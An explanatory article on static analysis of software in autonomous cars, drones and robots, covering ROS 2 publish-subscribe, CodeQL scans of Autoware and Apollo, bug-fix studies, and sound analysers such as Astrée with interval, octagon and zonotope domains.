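# Static analysis of software in autonomous vehicles, drones and robots

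## Static analysis and the software of autonomous machines

Static analysis examines a computer program without running it. Some tools search for defects, such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. Others try to prove that a certain kind of defect cannot occur in any run. Both kinds are widely used on ordinary software, and Iavich, Kuchukhidze and Lopata (2026) note in *Static Analysis Techniques for Embedded, Cyber-Physical, and Electronic Software Systems* that safety standards for cars and aircraft often require them. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots are cyber-physical systems, meaning that their software senses and controls a physical process, so a defect in that software can cause a collision.

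How much an analysis can establish depends on the kind of software under examination, and an autonomous machine contains several kinds.

### From sensor to actuator

Suppose a cyclist is thirty metres ahead of a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car's lidar, a laser scanner, sends out a pulse and times the reflection, which arrives after about 200 nanoseconds. The lidar's driver software uses that time and the beam's angle to calculate a point in space, one of many thousands in a "point cloud". In the layout that Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* describes, the cloud feeds both localisation and perception.

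Localisation works out where the car is. Autoware fits the new point cloud to a stored map using the normal distributions transform (NDT), and combines the result with satellite positioning and inertial sensors. NDT summarises the mapped points in each small block of space as a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and turns the new cloud until it fits best. All of this is conventional numerical code, usually in C++.

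The perception stage finds the cyclist, usually with neural networks. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, judged these the best technology for the purpose. A network takes in the point cloud and outputs a box with a position, size and label. Conventional code then tracks the box from one scan to the next.

Planning combines the box with the car's position, the map and the route to produce a trajectory, which specifies where the car should be over the next few seconds and how fast it should be going. Planning practice is changing. The Autoware Foundation's *News* page dates the release of Autoware 2.0 to 2 November 2026. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, version 2.0.0 still uses the hand-coded planner by default, but an operator can choose a trained network, the Diffusion Planner, when starting the software.

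Control then computes the steering and acceleration that will keep the car on the trajectory, and a vehicle interface turns these into commands for the actuators, the devices that move the brakes, steering and throttle. *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Balduccini, Griffor and colleagues, 2018) describes these last steps for an emergency brake. A calculation based on the distance to the object produces a request for braking torque, which the braking system converts into electric power and then into hydraulic pressure on the calipers. Sifakis and Harel estimate that the whole cycle, from sensing to command, has to repeat about every tenth of a second for safe driving.

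C and C++ generally dominate where deadlines are tight: sensor drivers, localisation, control and hand-coded planners. Python is common in tools and in training networks, and sometimes runs in the vehicle too. A trained network consists of a list of arithmetic operations, which a conventional program carries out, and a very large set of learned numbers, the weights. Li, Thompson and colleagues (2026) took a diffusion planner whose network had 18,398 operations, split it into three modules, and rewrote in C++ the loop that runs them repeatedly. An ordinary analyser can check that loop for errors such as access outside an array. Whether the car gives a cyclist enough room depends on the weights, which need separate methods that bound what a network can output. Autoware's *diffusion planner* (2026) comes as a file with its own version numbers, so the driving behaviour can change while the C++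 around it stays the same.

### Publish-subscribe

Autoware's components run on ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for building robot software from components called nodes. The nodes communicate mostly by publish-subscribe. A lidar driver sends its point clouds to a named topic, and every component subscribed to that topic receives them. Neither side calls the other directly. ROS 2's *Topics* describes the system as anonymous because a subscriber generally works the same way whichever publisher sent the data. Engineers can therefore replace a real lidar with a recording without changing anything else.

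This convenience makes static analysis harder. In a single program, a tool can follow a value through function calls. In a ROS 2 system, it can follow the value only as far as the topic name, which is just text. ROS 2 allows a topic to have no publishers, so a misspelt name is legal, and the component that subscribed to it waits for data that never comes. Message types catch only some mistakes. ROS 2 enforces that a field holds an unsigned integer, for instance, but does not automatically check what a number means. Its standard message for inertial sensors carries rotation in radians per second, and a programmer who puts degrees there gets no error.

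### The open systems

Much of the public evidence about static analysis of autonomous machines comes from a few open-source projects, because anyone can obtain their code. For cars, the main ones besides Autoware are Apollo and openpilot. Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, is written mostly in C++ and has its own publish-subscribe layer, Cyber RT.

comma.ai develops openpilot, a driving assistant for ordinary cars that requires the driver to stay attentive. openpilot relies more on learning than the default Autoware stack does. The release note *openpilot 0.11* reports that version 0.10 replaced the hand-coded planners with learned planning in 2025, and that the driving network in 0.11 was trained entirely in a simulator that is itself a neural network. The control loop, which runs 100 times a second, is a Python program (*comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, 2026).

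Even so, comma.ai maintains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that none of the system's functional safety depends on the network. A small separate device, the panda, sits between the computer and the car and limits the commands that get through. comma.ai reasons that doing nothing is always a safe option when an attentive driver is at the wheel. That would not hold for a robotaxi with no driver. But the design makes much of the system's safety depend on a small amount of conventional code, the kind that static analysis handles best.

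PX4 and ArduPilot are autopilots, the software that keeps a drone in the air. PX4's estimator computes the drone's attitude and position from sensor data. Its controller compares these with the desired values and computes a correction, which the mixer turns into commands for individual motors. Most of PX4's inertial sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and publish 250 times a second over uORB, a publish-subscribe bus. All the modules share one address space, so a stray write in a minor module can corrupt data that the controller uses. ArduPilot's core has about 700,000 lines, and its guide for new developers assumes that they know C++.

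Some drones also use trained networks. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology replaced PX4's chain of controllers with a network that sets the motor speeds directly. PX4 labels this kind of control experimental. Many flight-control boards have no file system, so developers following PX4's *TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM)* guide convert the network into a C++ source file. The network that flies the drone then appears to an ordinary analyser as a block of constants.

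### A loop with two bugs

Developers check most of this software by testing: they run it, on the road or in simulation, and watch what happens. John Rushby, in *Introduction to Static Analysis for Assurance*, a set of lecture slides from the research institute SRI International, shows the weakness of testing with a few lines of code that once froze Microsoft's Zune music players. The device stored the date as a count of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1, and a loop converted the count into a year and a day within that year. In simplified notation:

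```
while day > 365:
    if leap(year):
        if day > 366:
            day = day - 366
            year = year + 1
    else:
        day = day - 365
        year = year + 1
```

The loop subtracts one year's worth of days at a time until no more than a year's worth is left. On 31 December of a leap year, `day` reaches exactly 366. The loop continues because `day` is greater than 365, but it only subtracts a leap year's days when `day` is greater than 366, so `day` stays the same and the loop runs forever.

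A hurried programmer might change the inner condition to `day > 365`. The loop would then always end, but on that same 31 December it would subtract 366 from 366, and the device would show day 0 of the following year.

Testers commonly choose tests that take every branch in both directions. Such tests would catch the bug in the original loop, because only the value that hangs the device makes the inner condition false. They may well miss the bug in the repaired loop. Its inner condition repeats the outer one and can never be false, so no test has to use 366, the faulty input, which occurs once in 1,461 days. A single test with day 800 executes every line and gives the right answer, day 69 of 1982.

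Rushby points out that testing at boundary values would have found the second bug, and developers of vehicle software do test this way. For example, the checks in openpilot's safety code compare values with thresholds, so comma.ai tests them just around each threshold. This is sensible where the boundaries are few and visible. But testing only samples the possible executions, and with software a sample is a weak basis for predicting the rest. An engineer who knows that a beam holds at nine tonnes and at eleven can be fairly sure about ten, whereas the repaired loop works on days 365 and 367 but fails on day 366.

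### Reasoning about all runs at once

Static analysis replaces particular values with descriptions that cover many values. Rushby compares it to algebra, where working out 5×5 − 3×3 confirms one case of a rule, while the identity x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y) covers every case.

Inside the repaired loop, `day` is at least 366, so subtracting 366 leaves at least 0 and subtracting 365 leaves at least 1. When the loop ends, `day` is at most 365, so its final value always lies between 0 and 365. This is an invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches a given point. The 0 exposes the bug without anyone having to think of 31 December.

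The analysis ignored the calendar and allowed either branch on every pass, as if three leap years could follow one another. It therefore used an over-approximation, a set of behaviours that contains all the real ones and possibly some impossible ones. Tools routinely do this because exact descriptions usually grow too large to handle. For example, a tool could track only whether `day` is zero, small (1 to 365) or big. This is a simple case of abstract interpretation, which means computing with over-approximations of values instead of the values themselves. The answer is then "zero or small", which is still good enough to reveal the bug.

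A coarser choice gives worse results. Suppose the tool tracks only whether `day` is negative, zero or positive. Subtracting one positive number from another can give a negative, zero or positive result, so the tool warns that `day` might end up negative. An alarm is a place in the code that a tool reports as possibly faulty, and this one is a false alarm because `day` never becomes negative in a real execution.

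An analysis is sound if it misses no error of the class it covers, under its stated assumptions. Sound analyses usually over-approximate, which means they examine a set of behaviours that includes every real one. If this larger set contains no error, the real set contains none. A sound analysis for division by zero can still pass a program full of other faults, and its guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a sensor delivers values outside the range the analysis assumed.

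### Why every tool gives something up

No tool can examine every possible program and raise an alarm exactly when the program has an error. Suppose a tool could always report correctly whether a program will ever divide by zero. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tool on its own text, divides by zero if the tool reports that it never will, and otherwise stops without doing so. Either way the report is wrong, so the tool cannot exist.

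Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, provided some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A flight controller has a fixed amount, but checking every state is still impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents.

Rushby turns the theorem into a list of five wishes, of which a tool can have at most four: to miss no errors, to raise no false alarms, to need no human help, to accept programs with unbounded memory structures, and always to finish with an answer. His examples show different choices:

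- Commercial bug finders such as Coverity miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Their customers will not put up with many false alarms, so the vendors give up soundness.
- PolySpace, which uses abstract interpretation, is sound. It raises false alarms and may fail to finish.
- SPARK restricts programmers to a subset of the Ada language and needs their help in the form of annotations. In return it is sound.

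The slides appear to be from around 2009 and individual tools have changed since, but Iavich and colleagues still describe the tension between soundness and precision as affecting all practical tools. The theorem only rules out success on every program, so a tool can still do very well on a narrow family of programs. Rushby's example is Astrée, an analyser whose developers tuned it to the digital filters in the Airbus A380's software until it was sound with practically no false alarms.

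### Three questions about a trustworthy machine

People who commission such analyses usually want to know whether they can trust the machine. Balduccini and colleagues work from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which divides trustworthiness into safety, security, reliability, resilience and privacy. Under this framework, a system is trustworthy only if it satisfies all five. The first four bear most directly on control software. A safe system does not cause unacceptable harm, and a secure one withstands deliberate attack. A reliable system keeps doing its job under the conditions it was built for, and a resilient one keeps going or recovers when something has gone wrong. One defect can damage several of these properties at once. For example, a write outside an array may crash a drone's autopilot and also give an attacker a way in.

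Static analysis contributes to all four, but it is easy to overstate how much unless one separates three questions. The emergency brake can serve as an example.

A run-time error is an operation with an undefined or unwanted result, such as division by zero or access outside an array. For example, if brake software divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed, it divides by zero when the vehicle and the obstacle move at the same speed. Most static analysis tools start with run-time errors because they can look for them without information about what the software is meant to do.

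**Does the code meet its specification?** The specification might require full braking whenever the obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance. Code with the comparison reversed would violate this requirement without crashing. The repaired date loop has the same sort of fault, since it runs smoothly but produces a wrong date. Some static analysis tools accept a precise statement of the requirement and try to prove that the code meets it, though someone has to write the statement first. Rushby's warning that static code analysis "says nothing about whether code meets requirements" is too strong for these tools, but it is right for tools with a fixed list of checks.

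Code can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification makes wrong assumptions about the world. For example, if the specified stopping distance assumes a dry road, the car could hit a cyclist on ice. Analysing the code alone can't reveal this problem, because the code doesn't contain the actual road conditions. Analysts can add a mathematical model of the car and the road and prove properties of the combined system, but the proofs are only as good as the model. Sifakis and Harel think that simulation and testing remain the only realistic ways to validate a complete autonomous system in an environment nobody can fully predict. Their argument concerns the whole vehicle in traffic, so it doesn't rule out proofs about parts such as the brake controller.

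## Rule checkers and data-flow queries

A rule checker is a static analysis tool that searches a program for a list of suspicious patterns. It needs no specification and can handle projects as large as Autoware or Apollo. Most rule checkers are not sound, so a program that raises no alarms may still contain errors of the kinds they check for.

### From syntax tree to data flow

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, give an example from Autoware. The code trims a rectangular region of an image so that it does not stick out past the edge. In simplified notation:

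```
if offset + box_width > image_width:
    box_width = image_width - offset
```

This works for ordinary values, but C++ stores whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. If these are 32-bit unsigned integers, the largest value is 4,294,967,295. Any larger result wraps round, starting again from 0, which is called an integer overflow. With an offset of 4,294,967,000 and a box width of 640, the sum comes out as 344. The test is then false for an image 1,920 pixels wide, so the box keeps its full width even though it lies far outside the image.

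To find it, a checker first turns the text into a syntax tree. The top node is an `if` with two branches, a condition and a body. The condition is a "greater than" node, with an addition on its left and `image_width` on its right. The rule looks for an `if` whose condition compares a sum a + b with c and whose body sets a to c − b. Unlike a text search, this match doesn't depend on line breaks or variable names. The checker also needs the types, because the same tree is harmless in Python, whose integers grow as needed.

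Other errors depend on the order in which things happen. Take a made-up brake function:

```
declare gap
if lidar_ok: gap = lidar_gap()
if radar_ok: gap = radar_gap()
brake(gap)
```

The syntax tree contains two assignments to `gap`, but the bug is visible in the control-flow graph, whose nodes are statements and whose edges connect each statement to those that can run next. One path through the graph skips both assignments. The program follows that path when both sensors fail, and the car then brakes according to whatever number was already in memory.

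Data-flow analysis uses this graph to find which values can reach which statements. The tool puts a mark on each assignment and moves it along the edges until another assignment to the same variable replaces it. It repeats this until nothing changes. Three marks reach `brake(gap)`: the lidar value, the radar value and "no value yet". The last one causes an alarm, which is false if another part of the program guarantees that at least one sensor is working. The tool usually can't establish that guarantee.

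### From a message to an array index

An array index that arrives in a message could be any number, including one that a faulty device or an attacker chose. Taint analysis is a form of data-flow analysis that follows such outside values through a program. Suppose a driver program handles a sensor's packets like this:

```
n = ntohl(packet.channel)
slot = n + 1
ranges[slot] = distance
```

The standard function `ntohl` converts a number from the byte order of networks to that of the machine. Programs mostly call it on data that has just come in, so a call to it is a good sign of outside input. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in C and C++* contains a query for this case, written for CodeQL, the company's analysis tool. Its main parts are:

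- a source, the result of any call to `ntohl`
- a sink, any expression that serves as an array index
- a barrier, a variable that a surrounding condition has already tested

The query reports every sink that a source can reach without crossing a barrier. In the example, `n` is tainted from the start. Ordinary data-flow tracking in CodeQL follows a value only while it stays the same, so it would stop at `n + 1`. As GitHub explains, taint tracking continues because the new value still depends on the untrusted one. The taint passes to `slot`, reaches the index and causes an alarm. The query also passes taint from a loop's limit to its counter. If a packet specifies 40 readings and the program loops 40 times, the packet controls the index.

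CodeQL's designers gave up some soundness to reduce the number of alarms. According to GitHub's *CodeQL library for C/C++*, taint passes from `x` to `x + 100` but not to `x > 100`, on the grounds that a single bit is too little to matter. The query also treats any condition as a barrier if it mentions the variable and decides whether the access runs. Adding the condition `slot < 64` removes the alarm, as it should for an array of 64 entries. A mistyped `slot < 640` would remove it too, because the query does not compare the limit with the length of the array.

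Data-flow tracking can be local, within one function, or global, across the whole program. Global tracking finds more flows but is less precise and typically takes much more time and memory. In a ROS 2 system, even global tracking does not by itself connect a publisher to its subscribers, since only a topic name links them. An engineer can partly work around this by declaring the message parameter of each receiving function to be a source.

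CodeQL does all this by turning the program into a database. GitHub's *About CodeQL* explains that, for a C++ project, CodeQL monitors the normal build. Each time the build calls the compiler on a file, CodeQL copies the file and records its syntax tree, its types and what each name refers to. It stores the results in tables. A Java database, for example, has one table with a row for every expression and another with a row for every statement. CodeQL represents data flow as pairs of points in the program where a value passes directly from the first to the second, and a query can find chains of any length made from these pairs.

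Once the database exists, asking a new question means writing a new query. But building the database can be laborious. Cheng and colleagues had to rebuild old releases of each driving system, which meant tracking down dead download links and sometimes reverse-engineering libraries nobody maintained any more. Each database also covers only one language, so a query on a robot's C++ code leaves out its Python code.

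### Coding rules

Some rules forbid constructs that are legal but risky. The best-known set for vehicles is MISRA C, which a British motor-industry consortium first published in 1998. It forbids functions that call themselves, because they make it hard to predict how much memory the program will need. It also forbids requesting memory from the general pool while the program runs, because the request can fail, and it restricts automatic conversions between number types. A tool can check many of these rules from the syntax tree alone. Others, such as the rule against reading a variable before it has a value, are subject to Rice's theorem, so a checker will miss some violations or raise some false alarms.

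Alhanahnah (2020), in *Software Quality Assessment for Robot Operating System*, calls the enforcement of coding standards a necessity in safety-critical fields such as the car industry. These standards prevent many common mistakes, but they cover how programmers write code and don't specify what the brake should do. A brake function can follow every rule and still compare the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance the wrong way round. Conversely, code that breaks a rule may work correctly, and MISRA C lets developers deviate from many of its rules if they document the reason.

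The number of alarms depends heavily on the choice of rules. Alhanahnah ran the checker PMD on eight ROS 2 projects written in Java and got 33,533 alarms, of which 62% concerned code style. In Trail of Bits' *Taming 2,500 compiler warnings with CodeQL, an OpenVPN2 case study* (2025), three CodeQL rules about risky number conversions raised 1, 988 and 6,750 alarms on the same program, a tool for private network connections. The rule that raised 6,750 comes from the coding standard for the F-35 fighter. These counts don't show how many faults the program has.

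### CodeQL on Autoware, AirSim and Apollo

Cheng and colleagues ran CodeQL on 20 releases of driving software dated July 2018 to March 2024: eight of Autoware, seven of Apollo and five of AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for autonomous vehicles. The queries came from CodeQL's official library and covered 37 categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The researchers based the selection on two industry lists of serious security risks and on earlier research on autonomous driving.

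CodeQL found 12 types of weakness. Integer overflow made up 59.6% of the alarms, and improper input validation, meaning the use of outside data without adequate checks, made up another 16.1%. These percentages combine the alarms from all releases, so an alarm that stayed in Apollo through seven releases counts seven times. They also mostly describe Apollo, because the averages per directory imply about 200 alarms in each Apollo release, compared with about ten in Autoware and eight in AirSim.

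Integer overflow also looks less serious when CodeQL's alarms are separated by severity. In Apollo's C++ code, it accounted for 77% of the warnings but only 2.3% of the errors. Most of the errors concerned input validation. Some overflow rules are very broad. GitHub's *Multiplication result converted to larger type* describes one that flags any product of two variable integers that is then converted to a larger type. By that description, it would flag code that multiplies an image's width by its height and converts the result this way, although 1,920 × 1,080 is about two million and a signed 32-bit integer can hold two billion. Cheng and colleagues don't break down their alarms by rule, so it is unclear how many were of this kind.

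The alarms tended to persist. In Autoware the pattern stayed much the same for over half a year, and in AirSim for 15 months. Apollo's pattern changed after about a year, when errors in the project's own code rose markedly in version 9.0.0. Updates to outside libraries removed some alarms, and errors in one directory of Apollo's library code fell by 51 in the same version. The study treats long survival as a sign that problems went unnoticed or unaddressed. That may be right, but false alarms also persist, because nobody has a reason to change the code.

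In Apollo, the warnings clustered in code that handles sensors. More than half of those in its main modules were in the drivers, especially the ones for lidar and satellite positioning, and a bundled positioning library called RTKLIB had many more. This is plausible because such code does a lot of integer arithmetic on raw bytes from devices. But the study counts warnings per directory without dividing by the amount of code, so part of the pattern may reflect size. The evidence from the other two projects is thin. Autoware's perception directory averaged 2.5 warnings per release, and AirSim's warnings clustered in a library for exchanging messages with drones.

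Two authors independently checked a sample of the alarms by hand to judge whether they were real. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82. The study does not report what share of the alarms were real.

Two alarms in Apollo show how much judgement it can take to assess an alarm. The first is in a lap-counting function that subtracts a set number of laps from the number driven and is meant to return 0 if the result is negative. The subtraction is unsigned, so the result is never negative. On a 64-bit machine, two laps minus three gives about 18 quintillion. This alarm is plainly correct, because the test against zero is useless. The second is in a function that deletes a directory by passing a text command to the operating system. Part of the directory's name comes from an environment variable, a setting outside the program, and someone who controls that setting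 might be able to add a second command. But a person with that much access can often run commands anyway, so the danger depends on the installation.

The team then picked frequent alarms that they were most confident about and reported six issues, two to Autoware and four to Apollo. Autoware's developers accepted and fixed both issues, including the trimming code above, within a month. The study gives no outcome for the four Apollo reports. It therefore reports two developer-confirmed defects out of roughly 1,500 alarms, counting an alarm once for every release it appears in.

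Cheng and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses tangibly affect driving performance, but their evidence is the developers' reaction, and they did not show a vehicle or simulation misbehaving. The trimming error requires an offset of around four billion pixels, which no working camera produces, though a corrupted or malicious message might. It was still worth fixing because the repair is tiny and the same mistake once caused a security hole in the reference code for SHA-3, a cryptographic function.

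### Different tools, different alarms

Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, scanned Apollo, Autoware and openpilot in September 2025 with Flawfinder, Bandit and Semgrep. Flawfinder looks for risky function calls in C and C++, Bandit looks for insecure code in Python, and Semgrep matches patterns in the structure of code in many languages. Semgrep can also check a project's dependencies (the outside libraries it uses) by comparing their versions with lists of known vulnerabilities.

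| Scan | Apollo | Autoware Core | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder, C and C++ | 604 in 1,957 files | 26 in 605 files | 310 in 432 files |
| Bandit, Python | 121 in 314 files | 9 in 25 files | 1,179 in 481 files |
| Semgrep, own code | 71 | 7 | 57 |
| Semgrep, dependencies | 91 in 1,515 libraries | 0 in 0 libraries | 1 in 314 libraries |

The table is not a reliable ranking. The Flawfinder and Bandit rows count CWE labels, and one alarm can have several. The Autoware scan covered only Autoware Core, one part of the project, and the count for its dependencies is zero because Semgrep had none to examine. Most of openpilot's Python total falls under "improper check or handling of exceptional conditions". Bandit puts every `assert` statement in that category, and Python test files contain many of them, so many of these alarms are probably harmless. Haque and colleagues report no manual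 check of the alarms.

The kinds of alarm also changed with the tool. CodeQL's most common alarm in Apollo was integer overflow, but Semgrep reported none there. Semgrep's largest category across the three projects, with 34 alarms, was operating-system commands that outside data could alter. Several of the most severe dependency alarms in Apollo concern JavaScript packages such as ejs, which builds web pages. These packages probably belong to Apollo's browser interface and have little to do with steering.

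In an older and much smaller scan, described in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018) did count false alarms. They ran the checker Cppcheck on an early release of ROS 2 and judged 12 of its 19 alarms (63%) false. Of the other seven, four were memory problems in RViz, a program for displaying a robot's data. Two were in the default communication software, where one variable had no initial value and another was never released. The last was a possible attempt to print through a null pointer. With so few alarms, the 63% is weak evidence about today's tools. The team found more interesting problems by comparing the communication code with its specification. For example, the encryption used a 128-bit starting value where the standard requires 96 bits, an error that a general-purpose checker has no rule to detect.

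### The bugs that developers fixed

For *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,331 bug fixes that developers had merged by November 2023, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. They labelled each by its cause and the kind of repair. The largest group of repairs, 22.9%, improved path planning. Security accounted for 0.2% and concurrency errors, which involve the timing of parallel operations, for 0.3%. Nearly 900 fixes corrected bugs caused by flawed algorithms.

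One of the bugs was a single wrong name. When a message from the perception system was too old, Autoware was supposed to discard its signals, but it discarded those in a message from an external source instead. Both messages exist and both have a list of signals to clear, so the code had no fault in its syntax tree, types or control flow. A rule for detecting carelessly copied code might have flagged the name as suspicious, but only someone who knew the function's purpose could tell which name was right.

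Generic rules find code that would be a mistake in any program. GitHub's *CodeQL query help for C and C++* lists well over a hundred such rules, including ones for releasing the same memory twice, comparing an unsigned difference with zero and assuming that every year has 365 days. Of the repairs that Chen and colleagues counted, the most likely to involve mistakes of this kind are the 30 to memory handling, the 28 to data types and the 39 to variable declarations. These make up at most 7% of the fixes, and a checker would not have caught every mistake behind them. Another 166 repairs corrected code that misused a programming interface. A checker can find such mistakes only if someone has written a rule for that particular interface, which is likely for a standard C function and unlikely for a function inside Autoware's planner.

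A further 13.6% of the repairs fall under "data flow correction". In most of these bugs, the program passed the wrong data between its functions. A data-flow query can trace a value through the program, but an engineer still has to specify where it should have gone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the checkers. Developers fix the bugs they notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years if nobody attacks it. Compilers and checkers also catch some errors before the code is merged, so those never appear among the fixes. Chen and colleagues included only fixes confined to a single file, which probably leaves out many timing and integration bugs. Still, the alarms and the fixes hardly overlap. The scans mostly found overflows, buffer handling problems and unchecked input, while the developers spent much of their effort on how the car plans its path.

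Custom queries can narrow the gap a little. GitHub recommends CodeQL for variant analysis, in which an engineer takes a known vulnerability and writes a query to find others like it. For the wrong-name bug, a query could list every place where Autoware checks the age of one message and then clears another, but someone would have to find the first case by other means.

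## Proving the absence of run-time errors

Unlike most rule checkers, a sound analyser can prove that a program never divides by zero. Astrée and Polyspace, two commercial tools for safety-critical software in cars and aircraft, do this by abstract interpretation.

### Ranges, branches and loops

A drone hovering in a steady wind drifts unless it leans into the wind. Its controller can find the right lean with an integrator, a variable that adds up the remaining error over time. Programmers usually limit this variable so that it can't build up too far. In simplified notation:

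```
I = 0
repeat every cycle:
    err = read_error()
    I = clamp(I + 0.01 * err, -1, 1)
```

The function `clamp` replaces any number above 1 with 1 and any number below −1 with −1. Suppose `err` always lies between −10 and 10, written [−10, 10].

The analyser gives each variable a range instead of a single value. In the first cycle, `I` has the range [0, 0] and `0.01 * err` has the range [−0.1, 0.1], so their sum also lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

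The analyser follows every branch in `clamp` that could run and, on each one, keeps only the values that satisfy the branch's condition. Suppose the sum has reached [−1.1, 1.1] in some later cycle. Values above 1 become 1, values below −1 become −1, and the rest pass through unchanged. Where the branches meet again, the analyser joins the results into the smallest range that contains them all, which is [−1, 1].

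Joining can add impossible values. If a program sets `direction` to either −1 or 1, the joined range is [−1, 1]. That includes 0, so a later division by `direction` causes a false alarm. The analyser can avoid this by postponing the join and analysing the following code once per branch, but this takes a lot of computation. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes a version of Astrée that did it only in a few functions that the user had selected.

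The analyser needs a range for `I` that holds at the start of every cycle of the loop. It begins with [0, 0], runs the loop body on that range and joins the result with the starting value. The first round gives [−0.1, 0.1], the second [−0.2, 0.2], and the tenth [−1, 1], which an eleventh round doesn't change. A range that the loop body can't enlarge is called a fixed point, and it is an invariant because `I` starts inside it and no cycle can take `I` outside it.

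Ten rounds take little time, but with a factor of 0.00001 instead of 0.01 the analyser would need ten thousand. Analysers therefore use widening, which replaces a growing bound with infinity. After the first round both bounds of `I` have moved, so widening gives [−∞, ∞]. This range is a fixed point because it cannot grow, but it puts no limit on `I`. To recover a useful range, the analyser runs the loop body once more, a step called narrowing. Adding 0.1 to infinity still gives infinity, but `clamp` cuts the result down to [−1, 1].

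The analyser checks each operation for errors only at this point, so the temporary infinity causes no alarm. The sum inside `clamp` lies in [−1.1, 1.1] and can't overflow.

Narrowing doesn't always work. It fails, for example, on the simple smoothing filter `x = 0.9 * x + u`, where `x` starts at 0 and `u` is in [−1, 1]. Here `x` never leaves [−10, 10], because 0.9 × 10 + 1 is 10 again. But once widening has pushed the bounds to infinity, further passes change nothing, because 0.9 times infinity plus 1 is still infinity. Blanchet and colleagues solved this by widening in steps through a list of thresholds. If the list is 1, 100 and 10,000, the range grows to [−1, 1] and then to [−100, 100], where it stays because 0.9 × 100 + 1 is only 91. This range is wider than necessary, but it rules out an overflow. Filters that also use the value before last need an ellipsoid instead of a range.

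### Variables that depend on each other

A separate range for each variable leaves out how the variables are related. Suppose `own` and `lead` are the positions of a car and the vehicle in front of it, in whole metres from 0 to 1,000:

```
if lead > own:
    share = 500 / (lead - own)
```

The condition guarantees that the difference is at least 1, but it barely narrows the ranges. `lead` now lies in [1, 1000] and `own` in [0, 999], so the analyser calculates that the difference lies in [−998, 1000]. This range contains 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm.

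A relational domain tracks such connections. The octagon domain, for example, stores limits on the sum or difference of two variables. It records the condition as `own - lead ≤ -1`, which removes the alarm.

The computation an octagon requires grows with the cube of the number of variables, so using one octagon for a whole autopilot is infeasible. Astrée instead uses many small ones, each for variables that appear together in a block of code. Blanchet and colleagues counted 2,600 octagons in one program, with an average of four variables each. Only 400 of them made the analysis more precise, and later runs could leave out the rest.

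Fluctuat, an analyser from the French research organisation CEA, uses zonotopes instead. For a program that reads `x` from [0, 1] and computes `y = 2*x + 1` and `z = x * y`, Fluctuat writes `x` as 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then `y` is 2 + ε, and the shared ε records that `y` depends on `x`. Multiplying `x` by `y` gives 1 + 1.5ε + 0.5ε². Zonotopes cannot include squared terms, but 0.5ε² always lies between 0 and 0.5, so Fluctuat can replace it with 0.25 + 0.25η, where η is another unknown between −1 and 1. The result is z = 1.25 + 1.5ε + 0.25η.

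This helps if the program later computes `z - 3*x`. Subtracting the separate ranges gives [−3, 3]. In the formulas, 3x is 1.5 + 1.5ε, so the ε terms cancel and leave −0.25 + 0.25η, which gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0]. For `z` alone, the formula is less precise than the range method, giving [−0.5, 3] when the true range is [0, 3]. It therefore helps to run both methods and keep the tighter bound.

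A zonotope is the set of points that such formulas describe. It is always symmetric about its centre. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) sets out the mathematics for exact real numbers. Fluctuat extends the method to rounding errors.

### Rounding and NaN

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Suppose a robot stores a time `t` in milliseconds this way, sets `next = t + 1` and divides by `next - t`. The divisor should always be 1, but after about four hours and 40 minutes rounding makes it 0, and the program divides by zero.

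An octagon analysis that ignored rounding could miss run-time errors caused by it. Astrée therefore translates each floating-point expression into an exact one with an added margin for rounding before passing it to the octagons. It also rounds its own lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

Floating-point numbers also include infinities and a special value called NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0 divided by 0. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman (2026), in *LLMSec-AV*, show what this can do to steering code. In simplified form:

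```
steer = gain * (target - position)
if steer > max_steer: steer = max_steer
if steer < -max_steer: steer = -max_steer
publish(steer)
```

The position comes from a ROS 2 message, whose floating-point fields are allowed to contain NaN. If the position contains NaN, `steer` becomes NaN too. NaN is neither greater than the upper limit nor less than the lower one, so it passes both checks and reaches the steering.

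When `steer > max_steer` is false, `steer` is either at most `max_steer` or NaN. An analyser that overlooks the NaN case makes the same mistake as the programmer. A sound analyser has to record whether each variable might be NaN, and it has to assume that a number from outside the program might be NaN or infinite unless the code has checked it. NaN therefore remains possible after both tests, and the analyser concludes that at the last line `steer` is either between the limits or NaN. Floating-point arithmetic permits NaN as a result, so the analyser reports a problem only if it treats NaN as an error or the engineer adds an assertion that `steer` is finite.

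Suppose the engineer instead declares that `position` is always a number between −100,000 and 100,000. With ordinary values for the other variables, the analyser raises no alarm. This is correct if the declaration holds, but ROS 2 doesn't enforce it. At Bosch, Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund (2023) excluded NaN by default in *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry*. Excluding NaN is reasonable if other code rejects bad values before they arrive. Otherwise the program must check the number before using it.

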